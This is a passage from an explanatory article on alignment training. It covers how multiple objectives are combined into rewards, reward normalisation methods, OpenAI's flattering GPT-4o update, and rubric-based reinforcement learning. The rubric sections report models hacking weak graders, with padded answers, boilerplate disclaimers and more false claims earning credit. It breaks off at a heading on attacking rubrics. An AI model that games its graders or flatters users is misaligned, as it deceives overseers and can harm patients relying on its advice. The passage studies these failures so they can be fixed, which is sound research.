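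They argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way of handling this. Prover-estimator debate is a partial solution, because the estimator can assign a high probability to several claims failing together. But its guarantee assumes a fixed rule for deriving the answer to the main question from true-or-false answers to the smaller claims. An overall judgement of safety has to combine probabilities, and nobody has such a rule for it.

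Relying on generalization has a related problem. Developers could train a model on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it becomes good at designing new experiments that reveal dishonesty. To find out whether the skill transferred, they would need to judge the new experiments, which they can't do reliably. They would instead need a theory good enough to predict when skills transfer, or an oversight method good enough to check whether this one did.

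Bowkis and colleagues offer arguments and examples but no experiment, and they present both approaches as unproven. They suggest testing them on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or on research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training cutoff. In both cases researchers know the right answer and can measure whether a method helps people reach it. The first kind of test could include the swollen ankles case, with clinicians supplying the answers and lay raters judging. It would measure how close lay raters can get to clinicians, but would not detect errors that clinicians share.

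## Combining several objectives into one training signal

Suppose the medical assistant's reward has a term for every objective, and clinicians score each objective accurately. Each reply then gets several scores, perhaps 9 for completeness and 3 for brevity. Training needs a single number, so the company has to choose a rule for combining them. That rule determines how much completeness the assistant will give up for a shorter reply.

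### Four rules

Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average score that policy $\pi$ earns on objective $i$. The most common rule is a weighted sum:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi).$$

A weighted sum is convenient because the same weights turn the scores of each reply into an ordinary reward. But it also trades objectives off at a fixed rate, however low the score on one of them falls, so an assistant could omit an urgent warning to make its reply shorter. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that a high score on one objective can hide a severe violation of another. For limits that must not be crossed, they recommend a constraint or a strict order of priority.

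A constraint puts a floor $c$ under one objective and maximises another:

$$\max_\pi J_1(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_2(\pi)\ge c.$$

Algorithms usually enforce the floor with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works as an adjustable weight. They train the policy on $J_1+\lambda J_2$ and update the multiplier as they go:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(c-J_2(\pi))\big),$$

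where $\eta$ is a small step size. While completeness averages less than its floor, its weight keeps rising. Once it clears the floor, the weight falls again, possibly to zero. The designer only has to name an acceptable level of completeness, and the algorithm finds the weight that achieves it.

Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023, was an early use of this method on a language model. Raters compared answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they never had to weigh one against the other. The researchers fitted a separate model to each set of judgements and then maximised helpfulness while keeping the average harm score under a limit.

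A strict priority order maximises the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Policies almost never tie when scores are finely graded, so the lower objectives rarely affect which one is chosen. Practical versions therefore count the top objective only up to a threshold, such as being correct 95% of the time, and use the next objective to choose among the policies that reach it.

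The last rule maximises the worst score:

$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi).$$

Training on the lowest score compares scores on different objectives directly, so they need a common scale. If the company graded brevity out of 100 and everything else out of 10, brevity would rarely be the lowest score and training would mostly ignore it.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a softer version from research on fairness between people. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $v^{\uparrow}_1\le v^{\uparrow}_2\le\dots$, and gives the lower ones more weight:

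$$\sum_i g_i\,v^{\uparrow}_i,\qquad g_1\ge g_2\ge\dots$$

Equal weights give the plain average, and putting all the weight on $g_1$ gives the worst of the individual scores. Another option is to multiply the scores, which also penalizes a very low score but doesn't depend on each score's scale.

### Three behaviours and a coin flip

The rules can disagree even in a very small case. Suppose the assistant has three ways to reply, with these invented scores.

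| Reply | Completeness | Brevity | Equally weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Terse | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Middling | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With weight $w$ on completeness and $1-w$ on brevity, the exhaustive reply totals $10w$, the terse reply $10(1-w)$ and the middling reply 4. For any $w$, either the exhaustive or the terse reply totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the middling one. A floor of 4 on both scores selects it, as does maximising the lower score. The sorted version selects it if the lower score gets more than 60% of the weight.

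No weight selects the middling reply because it lies below the straight line joining the other two. If it had scored 6 on both objectives, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. Bao and colleagues point out that, in general, weighted sums cannot reach policies where the Pareto frontier (the outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse) curves inwards.

But a policy can also choose at random. If the assistant flips a coin between the exhaustive and the terse reply, it averages 5 on both objectives, which is better than the middling reply on both. If only averages matter, the middling reply isn't on the frontier, and the weighted sum's failure to select it is not a flaw.

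A floor has the same problem if it applies to an average, as in Safe RLHF. The most complete policy with an average brevity of at least 4 gives the exhaustive reply 60% of the time and the terse one 40% of the time, averaging 6 for completeness and 4 for brevity. No Lagrange multiplier leads to the middling reply either, because at any moment the multiplier is just a weight. Training will produce the middling reply only if the floor applies to each reply separately, for instance with a reward of zero for any reply that scores below 4 on either objective.

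In symbols, the choice is between the worst average and the average worst score:

$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1],\,\mathbb{E}[r_2]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1,r_2)\big].$$

The coin flip scores 5 on the left-hand measure and 0 on the right-hand one. The middling reply scores 4 on both.

The appropriate measure depends on the task. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of planning a journey. Someone who makes the same trip every day may want to balance cost, time and comfort over months, while someone else may want every trip to be a reasonable compromise. The medical assistant is closer to the second case, because a patient whose reply omits an urgent warning gains nothing from another patient's exhaustive reply. The complaint that weighted sums miss good compromises therefore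 matters mainly when every run must be acceptable.

### Whether one number can be enough

In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in "Reward Is Enough" that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. Vamplew and co-authors replied in 2022 with "Scalar Reward Is Not Enough". Vamplew had already argued in 2018 that aligning AI with human values is inherently a problem with several objectives. The 2024 paper restates this case, arguing that giving each aspect of alignment its own score may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward.

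The two sides were partly answering different questions. Silver and his co-authors were mostly concerned with where abilities come from. Someone could accept their view entirely and still doubt that a company can express everything it wants from a medical assistant as a single number.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate analyzed mathematically when an ordinary reward, which scores each step by the current situation and action, can express a task with several objectives. They found that in most cases it can't. For example, suppose people rank policies by their lowest average score on any objective. Always giving the exhaustive reply and always giving the terse one each have a lowest average of 0, while the coin flip between them has a lowest average of 5, so people prefer the coin flip. No single reward can express that preference, because under any single reward the coin flip earns the average of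 what the two policies earn and so can't earn more than both.

This limit is narrower than it may seem. A chatbot's reply usually gets one reward at the end, and that reward can be any function of the reply's scores, including the lowest of them. A single number can therefore be used to require that each reply be acceptable on every objective. This is harder for agents that act over many steps because, as Vamplew and colleagues point out, a non-linear rule has to apply to the totals for the whole run and not to each step. If an agent scores (10, 0) on one step and (0, 10) on the next, the lowest scores from each step add up to 0, but the lowest total is 10. When the rule applies to totals, the reward for the last step depends on the scores from all the earlier steps.

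Hayes and colleagues' more persuasive objections are practical. Trial and error, which the self-driving teams also relied on, shows designers only a few of the possible compromises. It also leaves engineers to make choices that belong to someone else, such as a government's choice between reducing flood risk and supplying irrigation. And doubling an objective's weight doesn't reliably double its effect on behaviour. The paper cites two studies of a controller for a clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of combining the two objectives, and some produced better controllers than the first study had found.

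A single number also makes mistakes harder to diagnose. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a household robot has smashed a vase and its owner wants to know why it didn't swerve. With one reward, the robot could only answer that swerving had an expected value 3.451 lower. With separate scores, it could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner might reply that the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, which would be a measurement error, or that such a small risk was worth taking, which would be a trade-off error. With only a single total, the owner couldn't tell which error the robot had made.

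Developers can keep the objectives separate for longer by training a range of policies with different compromises and letting people choose after seeing how each one behaves. This could be too expensive for very large models, so some researchers fine-tune one copy of a model per objective and blend the copies' parameters in whatever proportion the user wants. According to Vamplew and colleagues, most methods of this kind work efficiently with only two to four objectives, fewer than the medical assistant has.

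### How normalisation changes the weights

Most language-model training still combines objectives by adding their scores. The algorithm rescales rewards before using them, which can change the objectives' relative weights even when designers believe they have fixed them.

A widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It adds up each answer's scores to get a total $R_j$ and compares that total with the rest of the group:

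$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes answer $j$ up or down. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information. Suppose there are two objectives, each worth 0 or 1, and two answers per prompt. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are $-0.71$ and $+0.71$. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, so training pushes up an answer that meets both objectives no more strongly than an answer that meets one.

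Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each objective's scores within the group before adding them:

$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

It then rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts. Before this rescaling, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of $-0.71$ and $0.71$, but totals of 0 and 2 now give $-1.41$ and $1.41$.

In a test of calling software tools, a small model averaged 32.8% accuracy after training with GDPO and 30.2% after GRPO, and it used the required format 80.7% of the time compared with 76.3%. Removing the division from GRPO also separates the two cases, but the model trained that way could not produce the required format at all. The researchers also trained models to solve mathematics problems in fewer than 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On the AIME, a difficult school competition, models trained with GDPO were 2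 to 6 percentage points more accurate than those trained with GRPO and broke the length limit less often. The paper describes the advantage as consistent, but with the two larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate on several of the easier mathematics tests.

Normalising each score separately has its own drawback, because it can exaggerate small differences. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo et al., 2026) derives the objective that such methods effectively follow, which weights each raw score by $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $w_k$ is the score's assigned weight and $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation. GDPO calculates this deviation from the group of answers to one prompt, so the effective weight changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose a prompt has two answers, and the correct one scores 0.80 for brevity while the wrong one scores 0.81. Normalising turns both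 the correctness scores and the brevity scores into $\pm 0.71$. With equal weights, the differences cancel, and training treats the two answers as equally good.

Adding the scores without adjusting them also weights the objectives. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, observe that a plain sum gives each objective influence in proportion to how much its scores vary. If brevity scores typically vary by 20 points and correctness scores by 0.4, brevity has fifty times the influence. The designer intended these weights if they chose the units deliberately, but probably not if they used the scores as they came from two different graders.

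*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain sum of rewards and changes only what GRPO divides it by. In the paper's example, one of three rewards supplies 91% of the variance used to compute the divisor because its values are larger. CorrGRPO replaces that variance with the sum of the correlations between the rewards, so each reward counts equally in setting the size of the update, while the designer's weights in the sum stay the same. Averaged over four programming benchmarks, its 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.5% of problems, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.

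This result complicates the case for GDPO. In the example with two answers and two objectives, CorrGRPO gives advantages of $\mp 0.5$ whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Like GRPO, it fails to separate the two cases, yet it did better than GDPO on average at every model size in these tests. GRPO does lose the information that Liu and colleagues identified, but that loss may not explain much of the difference in performance between training methods. In both papers, the inventors of a method tested it themselves.

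### When one objective is easier than another

A weight may have little effect even when it means what the designer intended. In the mathematics experiments, keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. The smallest model reached an almost perfect length score within about the first 100 of its 500 training steps, while its accuracy fell.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the weight on length. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on the AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly started to write longer answers only when the weight was 0.25. A designer who halved the weight and saw little change might conclude that length was not the problem.

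A condition worked better. The researchers paid the length reward only when the answer was also correct:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is short enough and correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This condition expresses a priority order in a form that ordinary training can use, since a short wrong answer now gets no reward. With GDPO, adding the condition raised accuracy on the AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model had scored 55.4% and exceeded the length limit 86% of the time. Changes to the weight also had a steadier effect with the condition. The medical assistant's equivalent would be to reward brevity only when the reply contains every necessary warning.

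### Objectives that overlap

Scores rise and fall together under conditions of this kind, and also when graders respond to the same qualities. If a checklist and a reward model both give higher scores to thorough replies, adding their scores counts thoroughness twice.

Bai and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Meituan, try to remove the double counting with a method called reward-decorrelated policy optimization, or RDPO. It starts with a different way of normalising each score. Dividing by the standard deviation can give one unusual answer up to half of the total push in its group, so RDPO compresses large gaps between scores and spreads the answers along a bell curve. It then "whitens" the scores, which means transforming them so that they are no longer correlated, before adding them:

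$$A=\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf a.$$

Here $\mathbf a$ is the list of normalised scores for an answer, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones used to add up the results. The table gives results from a trial on a small model. Higher numbers are better.

| Test | Before RL | GRPO | GDPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
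| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 59.6 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 30.1 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 21.5 |

All three methods made creative writing worse, RDPO most of all. On Meituan's much larger LongCat-Flash model, however, RDPO scored 89.0 on the same creative-writing measure, compared with 82.5 for GRPO. It also did better at following instructions, but results in reasoning and coding were mixed. The large trial didn't include GDPO, so we can't tell from it whether RDPO's extra steps improve on normalising each score separately.

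There is also reason to doubt that whitening explains much of the gain. When two equally weighted scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, whitening multiplies their sum by $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and doesn't change the balance between them. Three of the four kinds of task in the training mix had exactly two scores. On those tasks, if the variances were about equal, whitening could do little except change how much the whole task counted relative to the others.

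With unequal weights it can do much more, and not always what the designer wants. Olaleye and colleagues show that when two scores have weights $a>b$, whitening turns the smaller weight negative as soon as the correlation exceeds

$$\rho^*=\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold correlation is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, training applies weights of 2.94 and $-2.01$, so it reduces the second objective even though the designer gave it a small positive weight. This happened in one of their mathematics experiments, where the reward for correct formatting overlapped almost entirely with the reward for correct answers. The formatting score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

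On tool-calling tasks with three or four scores, the same method reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten runs, but its accuracy on new problems was no better and sometimes slightly worse. The higher reward was therefore poor evidence of a better model, even though every term in it was accurate.

### A reward that names everything can still choose badly

All these distortions change the rate at which training trades one objective for another. Cross and colleagues ask how much harm a wrong rate alone can do, when no objective is missing and no measurement is wrong. They write what people want as $U(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ and the reward as $V(s_1,\dots,s_n)$. Both are continuous functions of the same attributes and rise whenever any attribute rises.

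Their Theorem 6.1 covers any bounded set of possible outcomes. For any level of value $\eta$ below the best people could have, some reward $V$ of this kind drives human value to $\eta$ or lower, as the system's power to optimise grows, if and only if the Pareto frontier contains a point $s^*$ with $U(s^*)\le\eta$. A reward can therefore value all the right things and still lead to the point on the frontier that people like least.

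A reward built around that worst point shows why. It drops steeply when any attribute falls below its level at that point and rises only very slightly when an attribute goes above. Every other possible outcome is lower on at least one attribute, because the point is on the frontier. With suitably chosen slopes, the loss always outweighs the gains, so the reward is highest at the point people like least.

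The paper's example is a system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It has accurate figures for the number of meals served and for customer satisfaction, and its reward rises with both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. At one extreme of this tradeoff, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and nobody enjoys them. Some reward functions are highest at this extreme even though they include satisfaction.

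How much harm a moderate error in the weights does depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people give satisfaction twice the weight of meals, but the reward function swaps the two weights. The numbers below are invented, and each attribute is scored from 0 to 100.

| Frontier | People would choose (satisfaction, meals) | The reward chooses | Share of the best value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
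| Quarter circle | (89, 45) | (45, 89) | 80% |
| Straight line | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | 50% |

On the rounded frontier, each extra meal reduces satisfaction by more than the last, so the reward is highest at a compromise between the two. On the straight frontier the reduction is constant, so the reward keeps rising all the way to one end.

The theorem proves only that such rewards exist. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible reward, which the model leaves out. Cross and colleagues also find that the worst outcome can be reached only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape. In most cases, optimizing a reward that includes every objective at least leads to an outcome on the frontier. This is weak reassurance, because the recommendation system that omitted diversity and well-being also ended on the frontier, with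 both at zero.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how changing the balance between reward signals can affect a released model. The update flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In early May, the company explained that it had added, among other changes, a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

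This could happen without anyone removing an objective. In an invented example, the main reward scores a flattering reply 1 point below a candid one, and users' ratings score it 3 points above. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.2, the candid reply still leads by 0.4. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, so training starts to favour flattery even though the main reward hasn't changed. In that update, the added signal was also a poor measure of what people want on reflection, so there was a measurement error as well as a trade-off error.

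OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or a test that removed the signals one at a time, so its account gives a plausible cause but doesn't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI was more definite about the checks before release. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for flattery.

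A separate test for each objective would have helped, provided that developers judged each test only on the failures it was meant to catch. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a model on school mathematics problems where success required both a correct answer and a particular format. They then measured how well an automatic format checker distinguished successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. During training, the checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51 as the share of answers in the right format rose from 42% to 98%. Nearly all the remaining failures were then wrong answers, which a format checker cannot detect. The checker had not broken, since it was still almost perfect on answers with the wrong format. In a related experiment on heart recordings, retraining a checker to predict overall success made it worse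 at its original task. A developer who retrains a safety checker this way may weaken it at a time when the model no longer produces the failures that would reveal the damage.

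## Rubrics: objectives written as criteria that an AI grader can check

A rubric is a weighted list of written criteria for judging replies to one prompt. For the man with swollen ankles, the criteria might be that the reply says amlodipine can cause ankle swelling, that it tells him not to stop the tablets without speaking to a doctor, and that it contains no false medical claims. An AI model called a grader reads the reply and marks each criterion as met or not met. The weighted total is the reward. As with the hand-written rewards for self-driving cars, anyone can see from the list which objectives it covers and how much each counts.

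Rubrics spread in 2025 because they extended reinforcement learning to tasks without an automatic check. Training against unit tests and known solutions had made models much better at programming and mathematics, but no test suite exists for medical advice. A grader can give such advice a single overall score, but it's hard to tell what the score rewards. In July 2025, "Rubrics as Rewards" (Gunjal et al.) proposed grading each answer against its own list of criteria. Other researchers soon applied the idea to following instructions, creative writing, healthcare and scientific research.

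Experts write some rubrics. Physicians, for example, wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. But training uses many thousands of prompts and expert time is expensive, so developers often have language models write the criteria. The criteria in RubricHub, a large collection of medical, scientific and other rubrics, were generated automatically from reference answers.

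### From marks to a reward

Suppose a prompt has criteria numbered $k=1,\dots,d$, each with a weight $w_k$. The weight is positive if the criterion describes something good about an answer and negative if it describes something bad. The grader returns $g_k=1$ if the description fits the answer and $g_k=0$ if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

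$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_{k}|w_k|}.$$

The answer's score is the sum of the weights for every good property it has and every bad property it avoids. Dividing this sum by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A designer can also phrase an avoidance criterion positively, as "contains no false claims", and get the same score.

A hypothetical medical rubric has nine criteria for things to include and one against false claims, all with equal weight. A short answer that includes three of the nine and makes no false claims scores $(3+1)/10=0.4$. A padded answer that includes six but makes a false claim scores $6/10=0.6$. Training favours the padded answer, even if the grader has marked every criterion correctly and the false claim would lead a patient to harm himself.

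To reverse the order, the criterion against false claims would need more weight than the three extra inclusions combined, or over a quarter of the rubric's total. Even then, the grader marks this criterion only once per answer, so false claims after the first do not lower the score further.

A rubric reward can therefore go wrong in two ways. The grader may mark a criterion as met when it isn't (measurement error), or it may mark every criterion correctly while the rubric omits or underweights something important (omission or trade-off error). In both cases the reward rises without the answers getting better, so a developer can't tell from the reward alone which error has occurred.

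### Errors by the grader

To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI trained the same model with a weak grader and with a strong one. They then had a panel of three other models mark the answers against the same rubrics. Any difference between the grader's and the panel's scores comes from how they marked the criteria, because the answers, criteria and weights are identical.

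Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model with seven billion parameters, was trained on 12,519 medical prompts in one set of runs and 19,806 science prompts in another, with rubrics from RubricHub. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its scores were not used in training.

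Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
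| Strong, medical | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The starting levels partly reflect chance, because a criterion also counts as newly credited if the grader's mark changes from one check to the next. The rise is stronger evidence of reward hacking. When training with the weak medical grader, the training reward kept climbing, but the reward calculated from the panel's marks rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Scores on HealthBench, which had its own rubrics and a different grader, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. When training with the strong grader, HealthBench scores reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

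The problem persisted in larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the panel scored their answers higher overall, but the share of rejected credits again rose by about 25 percentage points.

They also used AI models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the grader credited an answer that met only part of the criterion. For example, it might credit a reply that tells the man not to stop his tablets when the criterion also requires a reason. In 35%, it treated something as stated when the answer had not stated it. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related but less specific, such as a general remark about side effects where the criterion requires ankle swelling. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same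 proportions.

Running three expensive models at every check is often impractical, so the researchers propose a warning sign that needs only the model in training. They give the model the rubric in its instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then measure how likely the model would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average}\big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt and rubric})\big],$$

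where the logarithms are averages per token. The difference is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric would have told it to do. In all four runs it tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that reward. With the weak graders, a developer could have used it to stop training near the best point. But the panel's reward depends on the rubric too, so this signal can't warn of anything that the rubric leaves out.

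### Errors in the rubric

The strong grader kept the first problem under control, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the second in the medical model trained with that grader. They had the panel compare its answers with those of the same model before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

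For the second comparison, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

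Quality still fell less with a stronger grader. Training with the weak grader lowered overall quality by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on science, while training with the strong grader lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. But even in the best of the four runs, the judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model's answer only 37.6% of the time.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics explains the remaining loss. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%, far below the quarter that the invented example needed. The rest fitted neither group. The imbalance is hard to prevent because listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated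 or subtly false.

During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The theorem on omitted attributes would predict this fall in conciseness, since longer answers can collect more credits and lose almost nothing for their length.

Safety is the clearest example of how a criterion can differ from the objective it stands for. Most safety criteria rewarded a disclaimer, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The share of these criteria that the answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the judges' safety rating fell slightly. A model can add the same disclaimer to every answer without making the rest of its advice safer.

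Factual correctness fell because the model made many more claims, some of them false. When answers to the same prompt met more inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed.

### How much the comparison shows

The "rubric-free" judges were not entirely neutral. Their instructions were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A patient would probably agree with that ranking, but the instruction favours the untrained model's shorter answers. Without it, the judges might have preferred the untrained model less often.

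The size of the decline also depends on the questions. On HealthBench prompts, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points in the same kind of comparison, while completeness rose by 0.84 and conciseness fell by 1.38. The smaller decline can't be explained by HealthBench's rubrics putting more weight on avoidance (about 22.5%), because the model never trained on those rubrics and these ratings didn't use them.

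The panel is not a perfect reference either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's marks with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 means full agreement, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training grader scored 80.1 to 80.2. The panel may therefore sometimes have been wrong when it rejected a credit from the strong grader. Requiring all three members to reject a credit makes this less likely, unless they tend to make the same mistakes.

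The trained models were all small by current standards, and the researchers trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also did not retrain with a different balance of rubrics. Their explanation for the drop in quality therefore rests on correlations during training, and they present it as a hypothesis. Training on the same prompts with a much heavier weight on avoidance would test it directly.

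### Updating the criteria during training

One way to repair a fixed rubric with missing criteria is to add them as new faults appear. In 2025, Rezaei and co-authors proposed having a model compare pairs of answers during training and turn the differences it finds into new criteria. If an assistant started adding three paragraphs of disclaimers, for example, its developer could penalise them before the behaviour became established. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest such rubric updates as a next step, along with changing the weights and adding criteria against specific faults, but they tested none of these.

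A simpler approach is to append the same list of known faults to every rubric. This works only for faults that someone has already noticed, and each one takes effort to describe. Updating the rubric also changes what the reward measures, so a developer can compare scores from early and late in training only if both are based on the same criteria.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Another repair leaves the wording alone and changes which criteria count at each step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward and draw a new selection every step. All the answers to a prompt face the same selection, so their scores remain comparable. If $m_k$ is 1 for the criteria that remain and 0 for the others, the reward becomes

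$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

Many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well organised". If the grader accepts a bulleted summary as proof of organisation, a fixed rubric rewards adding one on every prompt and at every training step. Dropout randomly leaves criteria out, so the summary earns that reward only some of the time.

On average, dropout doesn't change which answer leads, but it makes some leads vary more than others. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both leads average 2 points before any rescaling. The first lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. The model should therefore learn more slowly from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from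 a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it happens.

They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token, so developers don't use it throughout training. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, as percentages.

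| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the score peaks. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Late in training, the grader still credited about 30% of science criteria that the stronger judge rejected, down from 37%. The benefit varied among the smaller models, and dropping 60% of the criteria in the medical runs did slightly worse than dropping none. Each result comes from a single run.

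A developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less from dropout, since the best scores with and without it are nearly equal. Dropout is useful when nobody can afford to run the stronger judge, because it reduces the harm from stopping too late.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the chance that all three are left out together is only 12.5%. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a unit. It raised the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at every model size. An existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most did worse than ordinary training in the medical test. Yang and colleagues suspect it concentrates training on the criteria the model is already learning to exploit.

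Dropout does not add the criteria that a rubric is missing. In the invented example with ten equal criteria, dropping five at random still gives the accurate answer an average score of 0.4 and the padded one 0.6. We can't tell from the benchmark scores whether this matters in practice, because the stronger judge also used rubrics. To test that, human experts or judges without a rubric would have to compare the answers.

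### Attacking a rubric before training

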